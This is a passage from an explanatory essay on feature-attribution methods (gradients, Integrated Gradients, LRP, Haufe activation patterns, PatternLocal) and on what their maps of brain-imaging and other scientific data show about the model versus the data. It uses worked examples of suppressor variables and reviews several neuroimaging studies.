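# Attribution maps from deep models of scientific data: evidence about the model or about the data

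## What an attribution map is and what it is taken to show

An attribution map is an array of scores, one for each input of a machine-learning model, meant to show how much each input mattered to the model's output. The inputs are pixels for an image classifier, the bases of the sequence for a model of DNA, and sometimes voxels (the small cubes into which a scanner divides the brain) for a model of brain scans. Computer-vision researchers developed many of the methods to check what their classifiers were relying on. Neuroscientists, cardiologists and geneticists have since applied the same methods to networks trained to predict a label from measurements, and they interpret the resulting maps as findings about the brain, the heart or the genome.

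In *Identification of critical brain regions for autism diagnosis from fMRI data*, Vidya, Gupta and colleagues (2025) analysed functional MRI scans from 884 people at 17 sites, 408 of whom had an autism diagnosis. These scans track changes in blood oxygen as a proxy for brain activity. The team divided each brain into 116 regions and correlated the activity of every pair, which gave 6,670 numbers per person. They selected 1,000 of these and trained a small network on them, which distinguished autistic participants from controls with 98.2 percent accuracy. They then scored the connections with a method called Integrated Gradients and counted how often each region appeared among the high-scoring ones. The calcarine sulcus, which contains the primary visual cortex, ranked highest under all three preprocessing pipelines. They concluded that the model had "captured genuine neurobiological markers"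 of autism, and suggested that tests of visual motion perception might be used for screening in primary care.

Researchers commonly use attribution scores to identify the features that matter most for telling groups apart. In *Deep learning identifies robust gender differences in functional brain organization* (2022), the researchers kept the top 5 percent of Integrated Gradients scores and reported that the corresponding motor, parietal and temporal areas contribute most to distinguishing autistic females from autistic males.

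### Three claims in one map

Between "this region scored highest" and "this region is a marker of autism" lie three separate claims:

1. The trained model uses this input.
2. This input is associated with the label in the data.
3. This region takes part in the phenomenon.

A model can use an input, the input can be associated with the label, and the input can take part in the process being studied. Each of these can be true while the other two are false. Suppose a network predicts from a brain scan whether a person is looking at a face or a house. One voxel lies in the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between the eye and the cortex. It takes part in seeing, but suppose it responds equally to faces and houses, so its activity is not associated with the label and the network does not use it. A second voxel lies at the edge of the skull. The experimenter showed all the houses late in the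 session, and the scanner drifted as it warmed up, so the voxel's brightness predicts the label but has nothing to do with vision. The network does not use this voxel either, because it has better predictors. A third voxel contains only noise, which it shares with an informative neighbour. The network relies heavily on this voxel, subtracting it to remove the shared noise from the neighbour's signal, although the voxel is unrelated to the label and to seeing. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable.

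Real cases are usually mixtures. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an Alzheimer's disease classifier that can reach its best performance using only a few brain regions, say in the medial temporal lobe. The disease may well affect other regions too, so a blank area on the classifier's map is poor evidence of healthy tissue.

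Which of the claims matters depends on why someone is examining the model. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish two goals that they think the field has conflated. An auditor wants to know what the model does, including on absurd inputs, and approaches it with suspicion. A scientist wants to learn about the world through the model and has to trust it first. The same map can be useful to an auditor but not to a scientist. In a well-known demonstration retold by Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues, a classifier separated wolves from huskies, and the map highlighted the snow behind the wolves. The map succeeds as an audit of the classifier, but it would not count as a discovery about wolves.

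Back to the autism study. What evidence does it have for each claim?

For the claim about the model, the team compared seven attribution methods using Remove and Retrain, a procedure that sets the highest-scoring connections to zero, trains a new network on the rest, and measures how far accuracy falls. Integrated Gradients produced the steepest fall, so they took it as the most reliable. But the new network's accuracy shows whether the deleted connections carried information that the remaining ones lack, which is closer to a fact about the data than about the original network.

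The main evidence for the claim about the data is the 98.2 percent accuracy on held-out participants. This is good evidence if those participants' labels were not used to select 1,000 of the 6,670 connections as inputs. The paper describes this selection as feature extraction, ahead of the cross-validation. If it used all participants at once, information about the test labels leaked into the choice of inputs and the reported accuracy is too high. Earlier networks that took all the connections peaked at 66.8 percent, according to the paper. The selection also removed 5,670 connections before the network received any data, so no attribution method can score them.

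To support the claim about the phenomenon, Vidya and colleagues cite genetic and physiological studies that also implicate the visual cortex. This is the right kind of evidence because it comes from outside the map, but it is weaker than it looks. Their introduction lists the frontal cortex, the temporal cortex, the amygdala and the cerebellum as regions that earlier studies have implicated, so there would also have been support for a map that ranked the amygdala highest. The pipelines agree with each other, but they all use data from the same 884 people, so any confound that survives the preprocessing shows up in all of them. Vidya and colleagues call the findings preliminary until someone tests them in more representative samples.

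### Decoders and encoding models

The network in the autism study is a decoder, a model trained to predict a label or state from measurements. An encoding model instead predicts the measurements from the label or the stimulus. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) uses $X$ for the brain measurements and $C$ for the experimental condition, so an encoding model describes $P(X \mid C)$ and a decoder describes $P(C \mid X)$. The standard encoding model for fMRI is the general linear model, which fits each voxel's time course separately as a weighted sum of the experiment's events.

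This difference in direction changes what "relevant" means. An input is relevant in an encoding model if it varies with the condition when taken alone, and in a decoding model if it adds information about the condition once all the other inputs are known. Weichwald and colleagues use two small causal diagrams to show that relevance for decoding is neither sufficient nor necessary for being an effect of a stimulus $S$. In the diagram $S \to X_1 \leftarrow X_2$, the stimulus has no effect on $X_2$, yet $X_2$ helps a decoder discount the part of $X_1$ that the stimulus did not cause. In the chain $S \to X_1 \to X_2$, the stimulus does affect $X_2$, but $X_2$ adds no information about $S$ once $X_1$ is known, so a decoder can drop it.

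Under their rules, if the experimenter sets the stimulus at random, an input that varies with it is a direct or indirect effect of it. An input's relevance in a decoder is not enough on its own to support that conclusion. When the label is a response, such as a movement the person is about to make, even an encoding model is ambiguous, since some hidden process could drive both the measured activity and the movement. A diagnosis seems to be ambiguous too, because nobody assigns autism at random, and age, medication or head movement may differ between the groups.

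The two kinds of model are more useful together. Weichwald and colleagues recorded the EEG (electrical activity at the scalp) of eighteen men whom they told to rest or to plan a reaching movement. Activity in the precuneus and the anterior cingulate cortex varied with the instruction but did not improve a decoder that already had the other components. Weichwald and colleagues inferred that the instruction reaches these areas only through other brain processes. A decoder's map alone would have left the areas blank, and a reader might have concluded that these areas had no part in planning.

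Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, argue that successful decoding shows that information is present in a form the decoder can use. Their example is a linear decoder that tells one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog. It should work as well on recordings from the retina as on recordings from the high-level visual areas, because the two photographs produce distinct patterns in the retina too, even though the retina does not sort animals into kinds. For the brain to use the information, later regions have to read it and act on it, and the accuracy of an outside observer's decoder does not show whether they do. Testing on new cats and dogs helps to separate an image code from a category code, but it still does not show that the brain uses the information. An attribution map computed from a decoder has the same limitation.

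Researchers nonetheless describe such maps in terms of brain function. *Analyzing Neuroimaging Data Through Recurrent Deep Learning Models* (Thomas, Heekeren and colleagues, 2018) uses a network called DeepLight to decode which of four kinds of picture a person is viewing, and treats the voxel scores as a way to study the association between cognitive state and brain activity. The paper also compares the scores with a general linear model fitted to the same experiment, a comparison many studies omit.

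### How the methods compute their scores

Let $f(x)$ be the model's score for one class, given inputs $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, and let $\phi_i$ be the map's score for input $i$. The formulas below follow Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues and *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics by Sarpong and Commey (2026).

The simplest map is the gradient:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

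This is how fast the output changes when input $i$ changes slightly. Some authors take its absolute value or its square. Gradient maps of images look speckled, and SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by averaging over many copies of the input with random noise $\epsilon$ added:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)} \left| \frac{\partial f(x+\epsilon)}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

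Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the size of the input, so that an input at zero gets no credit however steep the slope:

$$\phi_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Guided backpropagation changes the way the gradient travels back through the network. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass positive values on and turn negative ones into zero. On the way back, an ordinary gradient passes through a unit only if the unit was active. Guided backpropagation also discards every negative gradient, which keeps only the routes that push the score up. With $A^{(l)}$ for the activations at layer $l$ and $R^{(l)}$ for the signal travelling back:

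$$R^{(l)} = \mathbf{1}[A^{(l)} > 0] \; \mathbf{1}[R^{(l+1)} > 0] \; R^{(l+1)}$$

The resulting images are crisp, and they stay much the same when the network's weights are random.

Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation all divide a total among the inputs. Integrated Gradients needs a reference input $x'$, or baseline, that stands for "nothing there", often all zeros. It adds up the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

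$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

The scores then sum exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. The integral is needed because the output can saturate, so an input can have zero slope at $x$ even though it changed the output substantially between $x'$ and $x$.

DeepLIFT gets a similar result in one backward pass. It replaces each slope with a ratio of differences, the change in a unit's output divided by the change in its input as the network goes from baseline to actual data. It chains these ratios through the layers into a multiplier $m_i$:

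$$\phi_i = m_i \, (x_i - x'_i), \qquad \sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score as a stock of relevance and hands it down layer by layer. Each unit $j$ passes its relevance $R_j$ to the units $i$ that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed, $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ (activation times weight):

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} \, R_j$$

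Since the denominator can come close to zero, practical versions add a small constant or treat positive and negative contributions separately.

Grad-CAM works at a coarser scale. It takes the feature maps $A^k$ of a late convolutional layer, weights each one by its average gradient over the $Z$ positions, adds them up and keeps the positive part:

$$\phi = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{u} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_u}$$

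The result is a blurry picture of where the evidence for the class lay, which software then stretches to the size of the input.

Occlusion needs no gradients. Replace a patch $p$ of the input with reference values and record how far the output drops:

$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } p \text{ replaced})$$

Shapley values, from game theory, extend this by averaging an input's effect over all combinations of other inputs that might be present.

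These families overlap. In a ReLU network without bias terms, one common form of LRP is identical to gradient times input, and in simple architectures DeepLIFT closely approximates Integrated Gradients. Four of the seven methods in the autism study are Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two close relatives, so their similar performance is to be expected and should not be counted as independent agreement. Less closely related methods agree poorly. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

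### Three maps of one function

A function of three inputs is enough to see why. Take

$$f(x) = 10 \min(x_1, 1) + x_2^2 + 8 x_3$$

at the point $x = (2,\ 3,\ 0.5)$, where the output is $10 + 9 + 4 = 23$. The first input saturates: beyond 1, raising it further does nothing.

The gradient is $(0,\ 2x_2,\ 8) = (0, 6, 8)$. Multiplying by the input gives $(0, 18, 4)$. For Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zeros, the path is $(2\alpha,\ 3\alpha,\ 0.5\alpha)$. The slope for $x_1$ is 10 during the first half of the path and 0 afterwards, so its score is $2 \times 10 \times 0.5 = 10$. The slope for $x_2$ is $6\alpha$, which averages 3, so its score is $3 \times 3 = 9$. The slope for $x_3$ is always 8, so its score is $0.5 \times 8 = 4$.

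| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 6 | 8 | $x_3$ |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 18 | 4 | $x_2$ |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0, 0) | 10 | 9 | 4 | $x_1$ |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (2, 1, 0.5) | 0 | 8 | 0 | $x_2$ |

The three attributions each rank a different input as most important, and all three are correct. The gradient describes the effect of small changes at this point. Integrated Gradients covers the whole path from zero, and its scores add up to 23. The last row uses Integrated Gradients with a different baseline, $(2, 1, 0.5)$, as if that were the average person in a dataset. The scores now add up to 8, the difference between the model's outputs for this person and for the average person, and $x_1$ scores zero because this person's $x_1$ equals the average. Which region of an input has "the highest attribution"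 in a paper therefore depends on the method and, for Integrated Gradients, the baseline, whether or not the paper mentions them.

The calculation also used no labels, only a function and a point. A baseline drawn from the data would add typical inputs, but no labels. The same steps would produce a map whether the network was trained on patients with their real diagnoses or with shuffled ones. Any link between the scores and the data therefore depends on how good the trained model is.

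Freiesleben and colleagues try to build that link properly. A network trained with the usual classification loss approximates $P(Y \mid X)$, the probability of each label given the inputs, so it can help answer only questions whose answers follow from this distribution and knowledge of how the inputs vary with one another. In their running example, a network predicts pupils' mathematics grades from many attributes. To learn how the expected mathematics grade varies with the Portuguese grade, they average the network's predictions over pupils who actually have a given Portuguese grade. They also put an uncertainty band around the curve, which is narrow for middling grades and wide below 8 and above 17 on the twenty-point scale, where there are few pupils. Few attribution maps of brain scans come with a comparable measure of uncertainty. They stress that the method identifies associations,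 and that drawing causal conclusions requires further assumptions.

### Faithfulness, informative features and reference maps

Faithfulness is the degree to which a map identifies the inputs that the model's output depends on. *Challenges for cognitive decoding using deep learning methods* (Thomas, Ré and Poldrack, 2021) gives the usual test, in which removing the inputs with the highest scores should make the model's performance fall markedly. A stricter version calculates, for each removal, the squared difference between the total score of the removed inputs and the actual drop in the output.

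If removing a feature means setting it to zero, Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline has no error on the function above. Removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 10, which matches its score of 10. Gradient times input gave $x_1$ a score of 0, for a squared error of 100. If removal instead means setting a feature to its average value, $x_1$ stays at 2 and the output does not change. Integrated Gradients still gives $x_1$ a score of 10, so it now has the squared error of 100. A faithfulness score therefore depends on how the tester removes features, and it favours methods that represent a missing feature in the same way.

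A second problem with removal is that a scan with a grey block in it is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall either because the block hid something important or because the block itself is unusual. Thomas, Ré and Poldrack add that neighbouring voxels in fMRI are strongly correlated, so deleting them one by one at random ignores the structure of the data. They recommend testing whole regions, chosen according to a prior hypothesis.

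A faithful attribution map gives high scores to inputs the model depends on, which need not be informative features. An informative feature is statistically associated with the label, whether or not a given model uses it. Faithful maps of two models can also differ. The review *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* describes two networks that classify people by sex from brain scans. The first network's map ranked the cerebellum highest. The second's picked out regions of the default mode network (areas most active when a person is at rest) and left out the cerebellum. The networks and the attribution methods both differed, so the disagreement may be only weak evidence about brains.

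To check whether an attribution map reflects the data and not only the model, researchers often compare it with a reference map, an independent map of where an effect is expected, such as a standard statistical analysis or a meta-analysis of earlier studies. In *Reproducible sex differences in personalised functional network topography in youth* (2025), the researchers trained linear classifiers to predict young participants' sex from the layout of their brain networks, then tested each location separately for an association with sex. The classifier's absolute weights correlated with the location-by-location results at 0.85, which is decent evidence that the classifier relied mostly on informative features. However, both maps came from the same sample, so if the boys and girls differed in how much they moved in the scanner, that difference could have shaped both maps.

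## A two-channel brain decoder that has to weight a noise channel

A linear classifier's weights can also disagree completely with a test of each location on its own, and two channels are enough to show it. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe a pair of electrodes. The first records a signal of interest $s$, such as the presence or absence of an experimental condition, mixed with a distractor $d$, such as the heartbeat. The second records only the distractor:

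$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The perfect decoder subtracts the second channel from the first, so its weights are $w = (1, -1)$ and its output is exactly $s$. The second channel, $x_2$, contains no information about $s$, and a decoder that had only this channel could do no better than guess. But the two weights are equal in size, so a reader could wrongly conclude from a map of them that both electrodes pick up the activity of interest equally well.

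Suppose that $s$ and $d$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The best decoder that uses only channel 1 outputs $x_1/2$, with a mean squared error of 1/2. Adding channel 2 reduces the error to zero, so any training procedure that minimises error will give this suppressor variable a large weight.

In practice the second channel would have some noise of its own. Let $x_2 = d + e$, where $e$ is independent and also has variance 1. Then

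$$\mathrm{Cov}(x) = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(x, s) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The least-squares weights solve $\mathrm{Cov}(x)\,w = \mathrm{Cov}(x, s)$, which means $2w_1 + w_2 = 1$ and $w_1 + 2w_2 = 0$. The solution is $w = (2/3, -1/3)$, with an error of 1/3. A noisier reference channel gets a weight closer to zero, but the weight is exactly zero only if the two channels share no noise.

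A suppressor's weight can also be positive and larger than the informative channel's. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes have means of 1.5 and −1.5 on channel 1 and the same mean on channel 2, and the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. Channel 1 alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the label, and channel 2 alone has 0.04. The optimal combination reaches 0.92 and gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. Selecting only the channel with the largest weight would therefore keep channel 2 and drop the informative channel.

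### From weights to activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues propose to turn the decoder around. Write $\hat{s} = w^\top x$ for its output, and ask how strongly that output appears in each channel:

$$x = a\,\hat{s} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is whatever part of the recording is uncorrelated with the output. Taking the covariance of both sides with $\hat{s}$ removes $\varepsilon$ and leaves $\mathrm{Cov}(x, \hat{s}) = a\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat{s})$. Since $\hat{s} = w^\top x$, the left side equals $\mathrm{Cov}(x)\,w$, so

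$$a = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x)\,w}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{s})}$$

This vector is the activation pattern. In the first version of the example,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x)\,w = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the output has variance 1, so $a = (1, 0)$. In the noisy version, $\mathrm{Cov}(x)\,w$ is again $(1, 0)$, the output has variance 2/3, and $a = (3/2, 0)$. Channel 2 gets exactly zero both times.

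We now add a third channel to the first version, $x_3 = s + e'$, where $e'$ is independent noise of variance 1. The first two channels already recover $s$ perfectly, so the optimal weights are $(1, -1, 0)$. The pattern entry for channel 3 is $\mathrm{Cov}(x_3, s)/\mathrm{Var}(s) = 1$, as high as for channel 1. The last column of the table gives the decoder's error after setting the channel to zero. The error is zero when the decoder has all three channels.

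| Channel | Records | Weight | Pattern | Error without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $s + d$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | $d$ | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | $s + e'$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The weights describe the model, and the pattern describes the data. Channel 3 is tied for the largest value in the pattern, yet unplugging it would change nothing about the decoder. Unplugging channel 2 would ruin the decoder, even though its pattern value is zero. In practice, informative channels often get zero weight. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that a penalty on large weights, especially one that favours sparse solutions, can give a voxel zero weight when other voxels suffice.

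For a least-squares decoder, the separation is complete. Its weights satisfy $\mathrm{Cov}(x)\,w = \mathrm{Cov}(x, s)$, so the pattern is proportional to each channel's covariance with the target, and one could compute it without training a decoder. For other decoders, the pattern also depends on the decoder. If a penalty had held the weights at $(1, -1/2)$, some heartbeat would remain in the output and the pattern would be $(1.2, 0.4)$, with a false positive on channel 2.

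Researchers sometimes read activation patterns as evidence about the model. In *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings*, Angrick, Ottenhoff and colleagues (2021) turned recordings from 119 electrode contacts in one woman's brain into audible, though unintelligible, speech. They computed activation patterns for their linear classifiers and concluded that inferior and middle frontal cortices are "predominately employed in decoding". But the patterns are evidence that activity there varies with the classifiers' output, and a contact with zero weight could have scored just as high. The team had also chosen the 150 input features by their correlation with speech energy, which would tend to remove suppressors before training.

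Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding*, accept the theory but doubt how far it applies in practice, because covariance matrices are hard to estimate from the small samples usual in neuroimaging. The problem is milder for a decoder with a single output, since the pattern needs only one covariance per channel rather than one for every pair of channels, but each estimate is still noisy when there are few recordings.

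### Which attribution methods score the suppressor

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyzes how popular attribution methods score such a channel. It uses two features with correlated Gaussian noise, where only the first feature depends on the label, and derives a formula for each method's scores under the best possible classifier.

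The two-channel decoder illustrates the same point with simpler numbers. At a moment when $s = 1$ and $d = 2$, the input is $x = (3, 2)$ and the output is 1.

| Method | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated Gradients or basic LRP, zero baseline | 3 | −2 |
| Occlusion, channel set to zero | 3 | −2 |
| Smallest change that brings the output to 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Activation pattern | 1 | 0 |

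The fourth row is a counterfactual explanation, the nearest input for which the model would decide differently. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the decoder's behaviour around one input, recovers the gradient up to a constant. SHAP, an approximation to Shapley values, gives $(3, -2)$ if it replaces a missing channel with its average. Its scores depend on how it fills in missing channels, but the other usual choice also gives channel 2 a nonzero score. Wilming and colleagues report that a 2022 empirical study, on a 64-dimensional problem with the same structure, also found that most methods highlight suppressors.

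A few methods did give the suppressor zero. One averages the model's output over all the recordings that share a given value of $x_2$. The average is the same for every value, because the heartbeat does not predict $s$. (The curve of predicted mathematics grades from Freiesleben and colleagues is a plot of this kind.) The activation pattern and a version of Shapley values that divides up the explained variance also give it zero. All of these methods use the correlations in the training data, whereas a gradient needs only the model and one input.

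The group derives a requirement from this, which Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) call the statistical association property in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. If a method marks a feature as important, that feature must be statistically associated with the label. They argue that people who consult attribution maps already assume this. In their example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading. A doctor who saw age highlighted might wrongly conclude that older people are at greater risk. Likewise, a large weight on sex in a hiring model does not show whether the model favors one sex or uses sex to remove irrelevant differences from another variable.

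The requirement looks too strict for non-linear problems, because it considers each feature by itself. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two independent, evenly balanced switches is on. Neither switch alone is associated with the label, so a map that marks both would violate the requirement. Yet finding such interactions is one of the main reasons to train a deep network on genetic data. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only a linear case and that complex settings still need a clear definition of importance.

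One defense of the gradient and related methods is that the decoder does use the suppressor. Channel 2 has a weight of −1, and removing it raises the error from 0 to 1, so a map that left it blank would be unfaithful in the usual sense. Haufe and colleagues (2026) accept much of this. They say that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model actually uses, which suits a developer who wants to discard unused inputs. But this defense does not justify inferring from a high score that a feature is a marker of disease. A good result on an occlusion test cannot support that inference either, because the test rewards maps that show suppressors.

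Even the word "use" has two meanings here. A stronger heartbeat changes both channels together and leaves the output the same, but editing channel 2 alone changes the output. Attribution methods generally make the second kind of change, so "the decoder is sensitive to the heartbeat" is true of edited recordings but not of real ones.

### Causal rules for weights and patterns

The two-channel decoder is a case of the diagram $S \to X_1 \leftarrow X_2$ from Weichwald and colleagues, where channel 1 is a common effect of the signal and the noise. The signal and the noise are independent, but they become dependent once $x_1$ is known. For example, if $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 2$, then $s$ must be 1. A decoder uses this conditional dependence.

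Their rules depend on whether the condition comes before or after the measured brain activity. If the condition is a stimulus, an encoding model predicts effect from cause and a decoder predicts cause from effect. If it is a response, such as a movement, the reverse is true. Of these four combinations, only the encoding model of a stimulus supports an unambiguous causal conclusion on its own. It can also show that a brain signal is not an effect of the stimulus, if the stimulus was randomised and the signal is independent of it.

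When a least-squares decoder decodes a randomised stimulus, a non-zero entry in its activation pattern means, sampling error aside, that the channel covaries with the stimulus and is therefore affected by it. A zero entry is weaker evidence that the stimulus has no effect, because a channel can depend on the stimulus non-linearly and still have zero covariance with it.

Weichwald and colleagues inferred from their EEG recordings that an area which varies with the instruction without helping the decoder is only an indirect effect. This inference needs care, because channel 3 in the table fits that description even though $s$ acts on it directly. Channel 3 adds nothing only because the other two channels happen to determine $s$ exactly. The rules rest on the assumption that every independence in the data comes from the causal structure, which excludes such coincidences. (Causal-inference researchers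 call this assumption faithfulness, but it is unrelated to the faithfulness of a map.) With real data, a near-coincidence could have the same effect, since a small contribution to decoding may go undetected.

### When weight maps do find the signal

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, objected that the examples of Haufe and colleagues were special cases with weak signals. They took five minutes of resting activity from electrodes inside the skull of one patient with epilepsy, and kept 38 good channels. They invented an experiment with two conditions, A and B, and added an artificial response to the A trials, so the noise was real and they knew exactly where the signal was. They varied the number of channels with a response from 2 to all 38, and the signal-to-noise ratio from 1 to 8.

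They trained two linear classifiers, a support vector machine and a sparse method that groups the data by channel. Both ranked some channels without added signal highly, but only when the signal was weak, and these false positives rarely reached the top ten. Across all settings, the cosine similarity between the support vector machine's weights and the true signal averaged 0.66 for single time points and 0.84 for whole channels. The channel-by-channel significance test, which researchers often treat as the ground truth, produced false positives when the signal was strong.

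This is decent but narrow evidence that weight maps are not always misleading. A suppressor exists because channels share noise, and the study did not vary how strongly they shared it. A stronger signal also does not fix the weights of every decoder. If channel 1 records $ks + d$, the perfect decoder has weights $(1/k, -1/k)$, which are equal in size for any $k$. A support vector machine behaves differently because the trials nearest the boundary determine its weights, and noise affects it less once the classes are far apart, so some of the improvement at high signal-to-noise ratios probably comes from the choice of classifier. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda say it is hard to tell which of their simulated cases a real dataset resembles.

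### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

A deep network has no single weight vector to convert into a pattern. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, applied the conversion to every neuron separately. As *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021) sets out, the method treats a neuron's input $x$ as the sum of a signal, which determines the neuron's output $y$, and a distractor, which the neuron's weights cancel. The procedure has three steps:

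1. Run the training data through the network and record each neuron's inputs and output.
2. Compute a pattern for each neuron, $a = \mathrm{Cov}(x, y)/\mathrm{Var}(y)$.
3. Send the output score back through the layers, as in an ordinary gradient calculation, but with different multipliers. PatternNet replaces each weight $w_i$ with $a_i$. PatternAttribution replaces it with the product $w_i a_i$.

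When the three-channel decoder is treated as a single neuron, PatternNet gives $(1, 0, 1)$, the activation pattern. PatternAttribution gives $(1, 0, 0)$, leaving out the suppressor, whose pattern entry is zero, and the unused channel, whose weight is zero. For this decoder, it marks only the channel that is both used and informative, which is arguably what a scientist hopes an attribution map will show.

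The guarantee no longer holds when a second layer is added. The two-channel decoder can compute the same output in two stages, first $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 = x_2$, then $h_1 - 2h_2$, which is still exactly $s$. At the final neuron, $h_1$ has pattern 1 and $h_2$ has pattern 0. But $h_1 = s + 2d$ is mostly heartbeat, and its own pattern over the two channels is $(0.6, 0.4)$. Both methods therefore assign 0.4 to the suppressor, although the network computes the same function as before. A hidden neuron's pattern shows what covaries with that neuron, which may differ from what covaries with the label. This may partly explain why both methods have done poorly on non-linear test images with suppressors, a weakness that later work on the problem took as its starting point.

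### PatternLocal

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, ignore the network's internal layers. Their method, PatternLocal, explains one input at a time:

1. Simplify the input if necessary, for example by grouping the pixels of an image into patches.
2. Fit a linear model with weights $w$ to the network's behaviour near this input, using LIME or a similar method.
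3. Apply those weights to the training examples, which gives an output $\tilde{y}$ for each, and count examples more heavily the closer they are to the input.
4. Compute the activation pattern from these weighted examples, with a constant $\lambda$ for stability:

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{local}}(x, \tilde{y})}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{local}}(\tilde{y}) + \lambda}$$

Their test case has three inputs, $x = (s_1 + d,\ s_2 - d,\ d)$, and the label is the sign of $s_1 s_2$. The best classifier computes $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$, which equals $s_1 s_2$. Its gradient is $(s_2,\ s_1,\ s_1 - s_2)$. When $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = -1$, the gradient is $(-1, 2, 3)$, so the suppressor $x_3$ has the largest score. The covariance between $x_3$ and $\tilde{y}$ is proportional to $w_1 - w_2 + w_3$, which is always zero here, so at the same point PatternLocal returns a multiple of $(-1, 2, 0)$.

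That derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, but giving nearby examples more weight changes those covariances. If all three sources have variance 1 and the weighting is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the scores become proportional to $(-0.25, 0.75, 0.5)$, and the suppressor ranks second. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, the result approaches the gradient, so making the method more local weakens its ability to remove suppressors.

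Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on two benchmarks in which they knew the correct pixels. The first, XAI-TRIS, consists of 64-by-64 images of small block shapes on a noisy background. When neighbouring pixels share noise, background pixels become suppressors. PatternLocal beat the other attribution methods when the label depended on a combination of two shapes, and also when the shapes moved and rotated. In the hardest condition, with moving shapes and shared noise, simple edge-detection filters did as well as PatternLocal or better.

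The second benchmark adds artificial lesions to real MRI slices, and the network has to tell compact lesions from irregular ones. In the table below, the distance is how far the map's scores would have to move to coincide with the lesions, as a fraction of the largest possible distance, so lower is better. The share is relevance mass accuracy, the proportion of the total score that falls inside the lesions. The last two columns count only scores above 0.9, where the maximum is 1.

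| Method | Distance, all scores | Share, all scores | Distance, top scores | Share, top scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 3% | 0.102 | 17% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 3% | 0.196 | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 11% | 0.166 | 46% |
| Laplace edge filter | 0.131 | 4% | 0.185 | 0% |

These numbers do not support the paper's summary that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods. Over the whole map, it does worse than Integrated Gradients on both measures, and worse than an edge filter that does not use the network. When only the top scores are counted, it has the smallest distance, but Integrated Gradients places a larger share inside the lesions on average, with very large variation between images. PatternLocal improves most clearly on LIME, the method it corrects.

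The tuning also favoured PatternLocal. The team chose each method's settings by comparing its maps with the true masks on a validation set. PatternLocal had four settings to adjust, while the plain gradient, DeepLIFT and guided backpropagation had none. One of the four, the width of the neighbourhood, determines how much of the suppressor remains. Researchers working with real patients' scans have no true masks, so they could not tune the width this way.

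## Shapley values for correlated genes, faithful to the model or to the data

PatternLocal corrects LIME's scores with covariances from the training data. Shapley values come in two versions, one that takes such correlations into account and one that ignores them, and researchers disagree about which to use. In game theory, the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players. For a machine-learning model, the players are the input features and the winnings are the output. Let $v(S)$ be the expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in $v$ when $i$ joins, over every order in which the $n$ features could join:

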